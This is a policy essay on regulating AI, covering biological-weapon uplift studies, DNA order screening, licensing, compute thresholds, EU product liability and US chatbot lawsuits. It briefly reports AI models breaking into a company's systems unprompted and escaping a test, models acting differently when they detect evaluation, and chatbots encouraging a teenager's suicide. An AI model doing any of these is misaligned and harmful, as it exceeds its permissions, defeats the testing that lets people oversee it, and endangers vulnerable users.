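The usual argument for licences starts with biological weapons. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) responds by considering marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people could already do. It cites the alarm in 2010 after the biologist Craig Venter announced a cell with a synthetic genome. Congress held a hearing, and commentators feared that amateurs would make deadly viruses at home, but the feared disasters did not follow.

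Guha and colleagues examined a 2023 exercise at MIT in which students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how to cause a pandemic. The chatbots suggested four viruses, outlined how someone could make a virus from synthetic DNA, and named suppliers unlikely to check orders. Guha and colleagues found the same four viruses on Wikipedia, along with general passages on synthetic DNA and gaps in export controls. They concluded that a law aimed at language models could have the wrong target.

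The comparison was a useful correction to the headlines, but it covered only topics, not the quality of the help. An encyclopedia entry saying that biosecurity experts worry about synthetic DNA is less useful to a criminal than a list of careless suppliers, and it can't answer questions about why an experiment failed. Neither the students nor Guha and colleagues tested whether anyone could carry out the work.

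Later studies did measure the quality of the help. In 2025 Götting and colleagues published a test of practical virology questions that are hard to answer with a web search. Expert virologists scored about 22% on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%. In a small trial that year, Anthropic asked people to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. The trial came close to measuring marginal risk directly, at least for planning.

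Laboratory work has so far been a bigger obstacle than knowledge. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site had 153 novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks that resemble steps in making a virus. About 5% of those with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet, but the difference was not meaningful. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. Models can now provide knowledge beyond what Wikipedia offers, but those of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists. Today's models are much stronger, so last year's trial can't show how much they would help.

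The Wikipedia argument is even weaker for hacking, because Wikipedia can only describe a cyberattack, while AI models can carry one out. OpenAI's models broke into a company that nobody had told them to attack.

### Screening orders for DNA

Guha and colleagues ask in a footnote whether open models, laboratories that can make pathogens, or suppliers of the raw materials will multiply fastest. If open models will, the laboratories and suppliers may be easier to control. Guha and colleagues also note that the US did not track high-containment laboratories unless they received federal money.

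A law requiring every DNA supplier to screen its orders would be technology-neutral, because it would apply to a dangerous order whether the plan came from a chatbot, a textbook or a professor. Suppliers make DNA to order, and in 2018 Canadian researchers described how they had used DNA bought this way to rebuild horsepox, a relative of smallpox, without a chatbot's help. A supplier that screens orders compares each sequence with a database of dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. Many large suppliers do this voluntarily, but a buyer can look for one that doesn't. In 2024 the White House told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen, and in May 2025 Trump ordered a revision of those rules.

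AI can weaken this control too. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft used protein-design models to rewrite the sequences of known toxins on a computer, and found that screening software missed many of the new versions. The makers updated their software, which then caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Updating the software was much easier than removing the knowledge from every model would have been.

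For biological weapons, screening looks like the better first investment because it also stops people who never use AI. It would not help against a pathogen stolen from a laboratory or against hacking. The nearest equivalent for hacking is faster software repair, which is the subject of much of the June order. The order creates a clearinghouse to find flaws and distribute patches, and directs prosecutors to prioritize existing laws against computer crime. Neither measure depends on how an attacker found the flaw. But neither supplier screening nor software patches would protect a developer from its own misbehaving model, so the case for examining the model itself is stronger there.

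### What other regulators can measure

A licence for AI models would need a standard to test them against. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has one for medicines, and it doesn't depend on understanding how a drug works. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, although researchers still debate its mechanism. The FDA can judge such a drug because trials compare patients who take it with patients who don't. Every pill also contains the same substance, and the application names the disease the drug is meant to treat.

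Opacity alone therefore doesn't rule out a licence. Testing is a harder problem, because a general-purpose model has no single use to test and nobody can run a controlled trial of a harm such as a pandemic. Unlike drug trials, tests of AI models also have to account for users who look for jailbreaks and for some models behaving differently when they detect a test.

Aviation regulators have to deal with disasters that are too rare to observe. The US standard is that a failure that would destroy an airliner should happen about once in a billion flight hours or less. Nobody can fly a test aircraft for a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years. Engineers instead calculate the risk from its parts. If either of two independent systems fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is

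10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

or one in ten billion. This calculation fails if one fault can disable both systems. An AI model has no parts with known failure rates, and a second copy that checks the first may share its blind spots. Testing alone would take about three billion conversations without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate was below one in a billion.

Aviation licensing has failed as well. The US regulator approved the Boeing 737 MAX with flight-control software that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor, and 346 people died in two crashes. But investigators identified the software's role, Boeing rewrote the code to compare two sensors, and the regulator could check the change before the aircraft flew again.

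In a nuclear reactor, each split atom releases neutrons that can split others. The reaction grows if each split causes more than one new split on average, and dies out if it causes fewer than one. Engineers can measure how much a control rod lowers that average. Amodei's control rod has no such scale, because nobody can yet reliably measure how much one model speeds up work on the next. Even reactor regulators' figures deserve some caution. The US aims for less than one damaged core per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, but five power reactors melted down at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide.

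### Approving changes in advance

Licensing is also slow. The FDA's usual target for reviewing a new drug is about ten months, and an AI developer may have replaced the model under review by then. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, because both act slowly.

The FDA has already adapted its licensing of medical devices to AI systems that change after approval. A manufacturer that significantly changes an approved device normally has to apply again, which is awkward for a machine-learning system that may improve every time someone retrains it. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a plan for future changes along with the device. In its guidance for AI devices, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the planned changes, explain how they will make and test them, and assess the risks.

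Suppose a program looks for bleeding in brain scans, and its maker has trained it on images from only one brand of scanner. The plan could let the maker retrain it on a second brand and release the new version without another application, provided it still finds at least 95% of the bleeds in a set of scans kept aside for testing. Congress authorized such plans for devices in general, and the FDA then wrote guidance for devices that learn. A general law can thus allow a method that suits AI without requiring a separate licence for everything that contains AI.

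The approach works because the brain-scan program is still used for one purpose, and the plan can't be used to turn it into a program that diagnoses heart disease. A frontier model has no single purpose that would limit changes in this way. A plan could still cover smaller changes, such as stronger filters or fine-tuning that leaves the model's scores on hacking tests below a fixed limit, but a more capable successor would need a new review.

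### Why computation is a poor measure of ability

A regulator also has to decide which models need a review at all. California and Illinois use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in training. Engineers estimate the total with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

To predict a token, the program uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 10¹² parameters (a trillion) and 1.67 × 10¹³ training tokens therefore needs

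6 × 10¹² × 1.67 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁶ operations.

An inspector can check the result against the company's records of chip use.

But the formula counts only computation, so a trillion tokens of advertising count the same as a trillion tokens of biology papers, even though a model learns different things from them. Better methods also reduce the computation needed for a given level of performance. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that this amount had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a developer could match a 10²⁶-operation model with one eighth of the computation, well under the threshold. A small model can also gain some of a larger model's abilities with little computation by training on its answers. And a finished model often does better when given more time on a problem, which adds nothing to the training total.

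The gap is clearest for specialised models. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion units of DNA. The formula gives about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 2% of the threshold. As a precaution, Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect animals and plants out of the training data, though no computation threshold required this. Guha and colleagues mention a much smaller drug-discovery model that proposed 40,000 toxic molecules, including known chemical weapons, in under six hours.

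LawAI recommends filtering models by computation first, then testing what they can do. This is sensible, because a false alarm at the first stage only leads to some extra testing. The June order starts with the tests. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) instead proposes regulating large developers as companies, whichever models they build. That would cover dangerous internal research below the computation threshold, but not a small company with an unusually efficient method.

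Measuring computation may be more useful for limiting the pace of research than for judging a finished model. The AI Futures Project favours caps on the computation that companies use for AI research, because an inspector could measure that computation without deciding whether a particular model is safe.

### Licences and the companies that already have one

Guha and colleagues also warn that companies may support licensing because it would keep out competitors. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate to introduce licensing when his company was already ahead. The think tank AEI makes a similar argument against White House vetting, and expects a licensing regime to come to protect the companies already in it from competition.

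The objection is strong against a licence for AI in general, because a hospital that fine-tunes a small model, or a university that trains one, could not afford the lawyers and testers that OpenAI can. It is weaker against a rule that starts at 10²⁶ operations. At $2 an hour for each chip, the training run described in the section on Illinois would cost about $56 million, so the applicant is unlikely to be a tiny startup. But computing prices fall, so a threshold that nobody updates would gradually cover smaller companies that pose little extra danger. A legislature could limit the burden on them with a revenue threshold, a deadline for decisions and fees that rise with company size.

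Secret government discretion can also distort competition and hurt leading developers. Both companies that the government restricted in June were leading developers, and their competitors gained a few weeks. Published criteria would protect large companies as well as small ones.

Open models are harder to license. The federal framework exempts them, which helps researchers and small businesses, who can adapt a model without asking permission. Guha and colleagues add that open research lets many more people look for faults, and that American restrictions would achieve little if similar tools were available abroad. Releasing an American open model adds little risk if a foreign open model can already do the same things. If none can, the release gives attackers the new ability at the same time as everyone else, and the Commerce Department could not take the model back as it did with Fable.

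## Liability for harm caused by AI in Europe and the United States

Liability law makes someone pay for harm after it happens, which gives companies a reason to prevent it. An injured person usually has two ways to sue. In a negligence claim, she must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Under no-fault liability, which many countries apply to defective products, having taken reasonable care is no defence. For example, if a kettle burns her because its wiring was dangerous, the manufacturer has to pay.

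On the same day in September 2022, the European Commission proposed a technology-neutral liability directive and an AI-specific one. The first would extend no-fault product liability to all software, and the second would make negligence claims easier to prove only when AI was involved. The EU adopted the first in 2024 and withdrew the second in 2025.

### A product law that includes software

The adopted law, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces a 1985 law that left it unclear whether software sold without a device was a product. Software now counts as a product whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free, open-source software supplied outside any business activity is exempt, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for the software's defects.

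Under the EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. The directive's preamble adds that a company that gives a product "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable if that behaviour causes harm. Listing every conceivable side effect doesn't make a dangerous product safe. A manufacturer that can still update a product's software is also liable for defects that arise after the sale, including those due to a missing security update.

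The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It doesn't cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial losses, so someone rejected by a biased hiring tool can't bring a claim under the directive. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan leaves customers to bear any losses caused by its AI agent, and the directive would not change that.

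Information isn't a product under EU product liability law. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice was injured, but the court ruled that the advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. If a chatbot gave the same advice, its maker could argue that the answer was also just information. The user could reply that software which generates dangerous answers is defective. The user seems to have the better argument, since the preamble to the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive recognises that software can cause damage "through its execution". Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects the courts to have to work out which software errors lead to compensation.

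The biggest change for complex products is in the rules on proof. Suppose an insulin pump contains a learned system that sets the dose, and a patient collapses after an overdose. She first needs enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as the pump's log and her hospital records. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose its test results. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the pump was defective. If it complies but the cause is still too hard to prove, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. She does not have to explain how the model works at any stage. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

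This help isn't limited to AI. The preamble's examples of complexity include machine learning, innovative medical devices and the link between a medicine and an illness.

### The directive for AI alone

The withdrawn AI Liability Directive addressed a different gap in proof. Suppose an employer ignores the maker's instructions and feeds a hiring tool data irrelevant to the job, and the tool rejects a qualified applicant. She may be able to prove that the employer broke a duty and that the rejection cost her the job, but she may not be able to prove that the irrelevant data led to the rejection. The directive would have let a court presume that it did, if that was reasonably likely.

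| | Revised Product Liability Directive | AI Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Technology covered | All products, including all software | AI systems |
| Who could be liable | Mainly manufacturers and importers | Anyone at fault, including a business that used the system |
| Must the claimant show fault? | No | Yes |
| Losses covered | Death, injury, private property and private data | Whatever national law covers, which can include discrimination and lost money |
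| Help with proof | Disclosure, and a presumed defect or causal link in complex cases | Disclosure for high-risk AI, and a presumed link between the fault and the system's output |
| Position in December 2026 | Applies to products first marketed after December 8 | Withdrawn in October 2025 |

The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* (2025), which also mentions the technology industry's push for simpler rules. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that US vice president JD Vance had just criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris, but that the proposal was already in trouble. Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on the proposal, called the withdrawal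 a "strategic mistake" (Kroet, Euronews, 2025).

Some of the Parliament disagreed with Voss. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, its consumer protection committee considered the law premature and unnecessary. A study for the Parliament had favoured keeping the idea but extending it to all software. That was the better plan, because a badly configured scoring program can also reject a qualified applicant, and she has no more access to its code than to a model's parameters. The problem is therefore not unique to AI, though AI makes it worse, because an expert could at least trace the rejection through ordinary code. The withdrawal leaves the applicant to rely on national law.

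The surviving directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must have in place by December 9, 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), published less than four months before that deadline, lists three states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany passed its law on October 8. According to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), Austria still had only a ministry draft on December 4, so it will almost certainly be late. Courts in late states will have to apply their old laws and interpret them in line with the directive where they can.

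National laws may also differ where they are supposed to match. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden plan to make the presumptions easier to trigger, which the directive may not allow. A business group has asked the Commission for guidance on the presumptions, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*. Products already on the market stay under the 1985 rules, but a substantially modified product counts as new, so lawyers will likely argue about which updates to a chatbot were substantial.

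### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Without a new statute, American courts have had to decide whether a chatbot is a product. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, which had close ties to the company. She claimed negligence, defective design and failure to warn. She alleged that the company had made the characters seem like real people and had let children have sexual conversations with them.

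US product law has long distinguished objects from ideas. In 1991 an appeals court ruled against two people who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. It held that the book's contents were not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. Character Technologies made the related argument that its chatbots' words were speech protected by the First Amendment.

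In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She also declined at that stage to rule that the chatbot's output was speech. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case must assume the plaintiff's allegations are true, so she did not decide whether the app was defective. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle in January 2026 on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the design had caused Setzer's death.

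Conway's distinction between design and ideas works well for an age check but less well for what a chatbot says, because the company produces those words by training a model. The author of a mushroom encyclopedia chose each sentence, and a publisher can print the book unchanged. A chatbot's developer chooses the training data and what to reward, and these choices shape millions of future conversations. If a court treats training as part of the design, it can apply product law to a chatbot's tendency to say harmful things without treating every bad sentence as a defect.

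### Raine v. OpenAI and the suits that followed

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself in April 2025, make this kind of claim in their suit against OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to help write a suicide note. They blame design choices, including a model built to please him and a memory feature that made it seem like a friend. According to the complaint, OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but the conversations continued.

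In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It said that Raine had bypassed its safeguards and broken its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. These are ordinary defences in a product liability case. A power tool manufacturer might also argue that the user removed the guard and ignored the warnings, and the user might reply that the guard was too easy to remove.

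Many more cases have followed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, October 2026) describes eight new suits against the company by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs. That month Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the families, announced three negligence suits, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

People were encouraging others to kill themselves before chatbots existed. In 2017 a Massachusetts judge convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter for pressing her boyfriend, mostly by text message, to kill himself. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold anyone else liable for a suicide, though they make exceptions for hospitals and jails that had a duty to prevent it. Families suing over chatbots also have to overcome that reluctance, and a law declaring chatbots to be products wouldn't remove it.

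Under ordinary law, Garcia's claims survived a motion to dismiss and led to a settlement. Ordinary law has been much slower to establish what a safe design would be, partly because a settlement sets no precedent.

### Bills that would change American law

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle by statute that AI systems are products. It would let people sue developers in federal court for unsafe design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about safety. A company that uses someone else's AI system could also be liable if it substantially modified or deliberately misused the system. The bill applies only to AI, but most of its provisions are ordinary product law.

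Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead protect developers from some lawsuits over mistakes made when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their systems, provided the developers publish certain information about their models. The professional would remain responsible for checking the work. Both federal bills will lapse in January unless Congress passes them first.

A more radical 2025 bill in Rhode Island would have made an AI developer liable for some injuries even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. This liability would have applied when a model injured someone other than its user by doing something that would be negligent or criminal if a person did it, and the user had not intended it.

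Supporters of such bills usually argue that existing law has gaps for three reasons: nobody can find the defect by reading the model, the model may behave in ways nobody foresaw, and it has no intentions that a court could judge.

### Proving a defect in a model nobody can read

An expert can look for a defect in the code of software written by people and testify about it, but no expert could give the same kind of evidence about a large learned system. After Jean Bookout's Toyota Camry sped out of control and crashed in Oklahoma in 2007, killing her passenger, her lawyers had experts examine the source code that controlled the throttle. The experts told the jury in 2013 that flaws in the code could cause unintended acceleration, and the jury found Toyota liable.

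Drug cases have the same difficulty, and courts deal with it by using statistics. Suppose that a disease affects 1 in 1,000 people who don't take a drug and 3 in 1,000 who do. The relative risk, R, is 3. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the chance that the drug caused a particular patient's disease is roughly

(R − 1) ÷ R = 2/3.

Civil courts in the US generally require a claim to be more likely true than not, so some look for a relative risk above 2, meaning that exposure more than doubles the risk of harm. Neither the courts nor drug regulators require anyone to explain how a drug works.

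A model is easier to investigate than a drug in one respect, because a developer can run the same conversation thousands of times, while a patient can't relive the same year without the pill. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in 40 of 1,000 repetitions, and in only 5 of 1,000 with a cheap filter. The ratio R is 8, so there is about a 7 in 8 chance that the filter would have prevented the answer. The test also shows that a safer design was available, which many American courts require plaintiffs to prove in design-defect cases. It doesn't show that the answer caused the injury, because nobody can rerun the user's reaction.

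This evidence depends on having the exact model, its settings and the conversation, and a developer may replace the model long before a trial. A duty to preserve all three after a serious injury would be a modest AI-specific rule. The EU directive already helps in a similar way by having courts presume that a product was defective if the law requires it to keep a log and it has no means of doing so.

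AI therefore makes the existing problem of proof worse. The problem also arises with employees, whose reasons for a decision may be hidden, and with animals, although a witness can usually prove a dog bite without an expert.

### Foreseeing behaviour nobody designed

A person is usually negligent only if she could have foreseen the harm. Courts usually ask whether she could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not how it would come about. A developer may therefore not escape liability by arguing that it could not have foreseen an ability or a habit that appeared during training. In a 1963 Scottish case, workers left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that nobody would have predicted. The workers' employer was still liable, because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children could play with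 them.

Developers publish long lists of what their models might do wrong, which makes it harder for them to argue that such harms were unforeseeable. After the intrusion into Hugging Face, a developer could hardly argue that a model breaking out of a test was unforeseeable.

A woman is suing OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A gun shop or a therapist might make the same argument. In 1976 California's highest court ruled that a therapist who should know that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. It is a new question whether a company has a similar duty because of what its software can detect in a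 conversation, but a company that scanned emails for keywords would face the same question.

Some liability rules also don't require the defendant to have foreseen the harm. The owner of a tiger is liable if it mauls someone, however carefully he kept it, and in many places a dog's owner is liable once he knows that the dog is dangerous. Employers can be liable for surprising acts by their staff. In 1968 a US appeals court made the government pay after a drunken Coast Guard sailor, returning to his ship at night, opened the valves of a dry dock and partly sank it. The court found it enough that sailors on leave drink and sometimes do damage when they return, and did not require anyone to have predicted what he did with the valves.

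Medicines are the closest comparison to AI, because a manufacturer can test a drug properly and still miss a side effect. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Member states can exclude or limit this defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany will keep it except for products of genetic engineering.

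AI developers will try this defence, but it should succeed less often than they might hope. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation in 100,000, about 300,000 realistic tests would probably reveal it (see the calculation in the section on Illinois). Finding such a defect is expensive but possible. The defence is stronger for behaviour that the model hides during tests.

### Fault without intentions

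Intention matters for fraud, murder and some other wrongs, but not for product liability or negligence. If a human adviser lies to a client to make a sale, the adviser has committed fraud and the employer may have to pay for it. If a salesperson writes the lie into a program, the intention is the salesperson's. But a machine-learning system may mislead the client even though nobody at the company meant it to, and the law doesn't recognise the system as having intentions.

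This gap is unique to AI by the replacement test, because it disappears when a person or written software does the job instead. It is also narrow, because the client can still sue for negligence and consumer law often forbids misleading statements whether or not anyone meant to mislead. Hugging Face could also sue OpenAI for negligence without proving that anyone intended the intrusion, though it might have trouble recovering purely financial losses.

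The gap does matter for employers' liability. An employer is normally liable for harm an employee causes at work only if the employee committed a wrong. If only a person can commit a wrong, an employer could reduce its liability by replacing its staff with AI agents. The Rhode Island bill dealt with this by judging the model's conduct as if a person had done it. Animal law has never needed that step, because it makes the owner liable regardless of the animal's state of mind.

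Some courts and lawmakers have rejected the idea that a company can avoid liability by blaming its AI system. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care or that something else caused the injury.

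### Damage larger than a company's assets

Even perfect rules on proof and fault can't make a company pay more than it has. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 paper by Steven Shavell. If p is the chance of an accident, L the damage and A the company's assets, then

expected damage = p × L

expected payment = p × the smaller of L and A.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and its developer is worth $50 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer's expected payment is only $50 million, or 5% of that. A safeguard that costs $100 million and halves the risk would reduce the expected damage by $500 million but the developer's expected payment by only $25 million, so a developer that considered only its own liability would not buy it. Its managers presumably also care about human lives and might buy the safeguard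 for that reason, rather than because of liability.

The nuclear industry had this problem in the 1950s, when companies hesitated to build reactors because a single accident could bankrupt them. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combined private insurance with a government guarantee and capped total liability. Each large reactor site must now carry $500 million in insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, for a total of roughly $16 billion. This gives victims a fund and each owner a reason to care about safety at other plants, but the cap shifts losses above it to victims or the public.

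The financial cover required of a nuclear operator can fall far short of the harm, as it did at Fukushima. Japan did not cap the operator's liability, but it required cover of only ¥120 billion for the plant. Compensation has since passed ¥10 trillion, and the operator could pay only with the help of a state-backed fund. The EU's new product liability directive makes an exception for a danger of this size by excluding nuclear accidents that international treaties already cover.

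Oil tanker spills led to a similar system. When the Torrey Canyon ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, its owner had few assets other than tankers. Treaties signed in 1969 and 1971 made shipowners liable without fault, required them to carry insurance, and set up an additional fund paid for by companies that receive oil shipped by sea. BP was large enough to survive the 2010 spill from the Deepwater Horizon offshore drilling rig, which cost it about $65 billion. The same cost would have bankrupted the $50 billion developer in the example.

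By the replacement test, damage that exceeds a company's assets is a general problem of dangerous industries. A small company cannot run a nuclear reactor, but it can release an AI model that millions of people use, so AI may make the problem larger.

Compulsory insurance, the obvious remedy, would be hard to extend to AI because no insurer could pay a $1 trillion claim, and insurers have no record of AI disasters from which to set a price. A shared fund would cover more of the damage than a single policy, but not all of it. In 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts award extra damages after smaller accidents that reveal a risk of a much larger one.

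In the example, the developer's assets don't cover $950 billion of the possible damage, or $950 million in expected terms. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that the model will first cause a small accident exposing the same danger. Punitive damages of $9.5 billion for that accident would add $950 million to the developer's expected payments, and the developer could afford them. But a jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that had never happened. The US Supreme Court has also said punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, so a $10 million accident would normally support less than $100 million in punitive damages. Weil's plan would probably need a statute, and it would do nothing about a disaster that came without a smaller accident first.

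### The case against a separate law

*The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* (Lyons, 2025) argues that liability should depend on the harm, not the tool. A candidate rejected because of his race suffers the same harm whether the cause was a biased supervisor, a faulty spreadsheet or an algorithm. If only the algorithm brings extra liability, employers may keep the supervisor, even when the algorithm is fairer and easier to test. Lyons prefers Utah's approach, under which a company can't use AI as an excuse for breaking consumer law.

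Lyons's argument is strong against laws that punish the same conduct more heavily because AI was involved, but weaker against rules that help a claimant prove what happened. The supervisor in Lyons's example can answer questions in court, and an expert can examine the spreadsheet. If someone harmed by an algorithm has the same rights but no practical way to prove her case, equal rules protect her less. The EU directive avoids this dilemma by making proof easier for any product that is complex enough. New York City's law on hiring software, one of Lyons's examples, fits the argument poorly because it requires audits and notices but doesn't decide who compensates a rejected applicant.

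*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that new technologies from the printing press to the elevator have caused alarm and then hasty laws, which tend to favour established companies and become outdated. General principles on injury, fraud and contract have lasted, the paper argues, because they don't depend on a particular technology. Judges can adapt them to real cases, whereas legislators have to guess what a technology will become.

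The mushroom case and the ruling in Garcia's suit support Dickinson, since a judge applied an old distinction to a new product without help from Congress. But judges can adapt the law only if cases reach judgment, and companies have good reason to settle the ones they might lose. Elevators are a mixed example because ordinary injury law applied to them, but American states and cities also adopted elevator codes and inspections. Few passengers would want to rely on the right to sue instead of those rules.

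Other critics of technology-specific regulation would rely more on liability. In *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024) object to the detailed safety duties proposed for the EU's AI Act, such as a requirement that training data be "free of errors and complete". They would make liability the main tool and divide it between developers and the companies that deploy AI, depending partly on where the harm originates. The threat of liability would lead companies to keep track of what went into a system and how to retrain it. Liability would work best for frequent, moderate harms, because a company can learn from early claims and pay them, and much less well for a disaster that bankrupts the company.

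Ordinary liability gives startups one advantage, which complicates the claim by Lyons and Dickinson that special rules favour large companies. Legal costs are a heavier burden for a startup, but a startup with $10 million has less to lose from a $1 billion accident than a large company does, so it has less reason to prevent one. Requiring both to carry insurance would remove that advantage but also make it harder for small companies to enter the market.

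## When a rule written for AI helps and when it hinders

In the 1990s, when some law schools began to teach internet law as a separate subject, lawyers had an argument like the one over AI liability. Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, told a 1996 conference on the subject that it might as well be "the law of the horse". Courts have decided many cases about horse sales, people kicked by horses and veterinary care for horses. A course on those cases would teach less than courses on contract and injury law, because no legal principle connects them. Easterbrook advised getting the general law right and then applying it to computers.

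Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, replied in 1999 that general law depends on unstated facts about the world. A ban on selling pornography to children worked fairly well in shops because the shopkeeper could see how old a customer was. The same ban did much less online because website operators couldn't see their customers' ages.

The arguments for and against writing law for a specific technology both apply to AI. A statute that covers hiring bias, election fakes and pandemics because all three may involve a computer is a "law of the horse", a set of unrelated problems grouped by a shared object. But product liability law has relied on experts who can read a product's source code, much as the ban on selling pornography to children relied on shopkeepers who could see a buyer's age, and no expert can read a large learned system that way.

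### Lasting principles and late remedies

Dickinson, who argues that general principles outlast the technologies they govern, gives several reasons why laws about a single technology go wrong. One, drawn from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that legislators have to guess how people use a technology, because that knowledge is scattered among its users and keeps changing. American agencies then find their own rules hard to correct, a problem scholars call ossification, because every amendment requires a long procedure and may end in court. Many agencies instead leave the old rule alone or issue informal guidance, which gets less public scrutiny.

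Dickinson cites a recent example from Mississippi to support the charge that such laws protect large companies. The state requires social media platforms to verify their users' ages. Bluesky, a small competitor to the major platforms, stopped operating there, and Mastodon, another small competitor, said it lacked the means to comply. This is good evidence that a costly duty can drive out small firms, but the harm came from imposing the duty on firms of every size. A technology-neutral law that made every business check its customers' ages would be at least as hard on small firms.

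The main weakness of Dickinson's alternative is its timing. Courts develop general principles by deciding cases, and a case usually begins with an injury. In 1937 an American company sold an antibiotic dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. No law required the company to test the medicine for safety. After the deaths, federal officials could seize it under a general rule on labels, but only because the label happened to call it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and it contained none. Congress responded the next year by requiring manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

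General law has also failed to cover as much as Dickinson expects. In the 1980s two British men used someone else's password to get into an early online service and looked at Prince Philip's mailbox. Prosecutors charged them with forgery, but in 1988 Britain's highest court ruled that forgery law did not apply. Parliament passed a law against computer misuse two years later. Its American equivalent, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is one of Dickinson's case studies of what goes wrong with technology-specific law. Prosecutors did use it against people who misused computers they were allowed to use, until the Supreme Court narrowed it in 2021. Yet lawyers now treat this law, which was written for a new technology, as part of the ordinary law that might apply when an AI model breaks into a company's systems.

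### Agencies that already regulate AI

Free-market institutes have long argued, more practically, that plenty of law already exists. Adam Thierer, then at the Mercatus Center, argued in a 2014 book that people should be free to try new technologies without asking permission, and that existing law could deal with most of the harm. Regulators with very different politics have agreed that existing law applies to AI. In 2023 Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden, said there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books".

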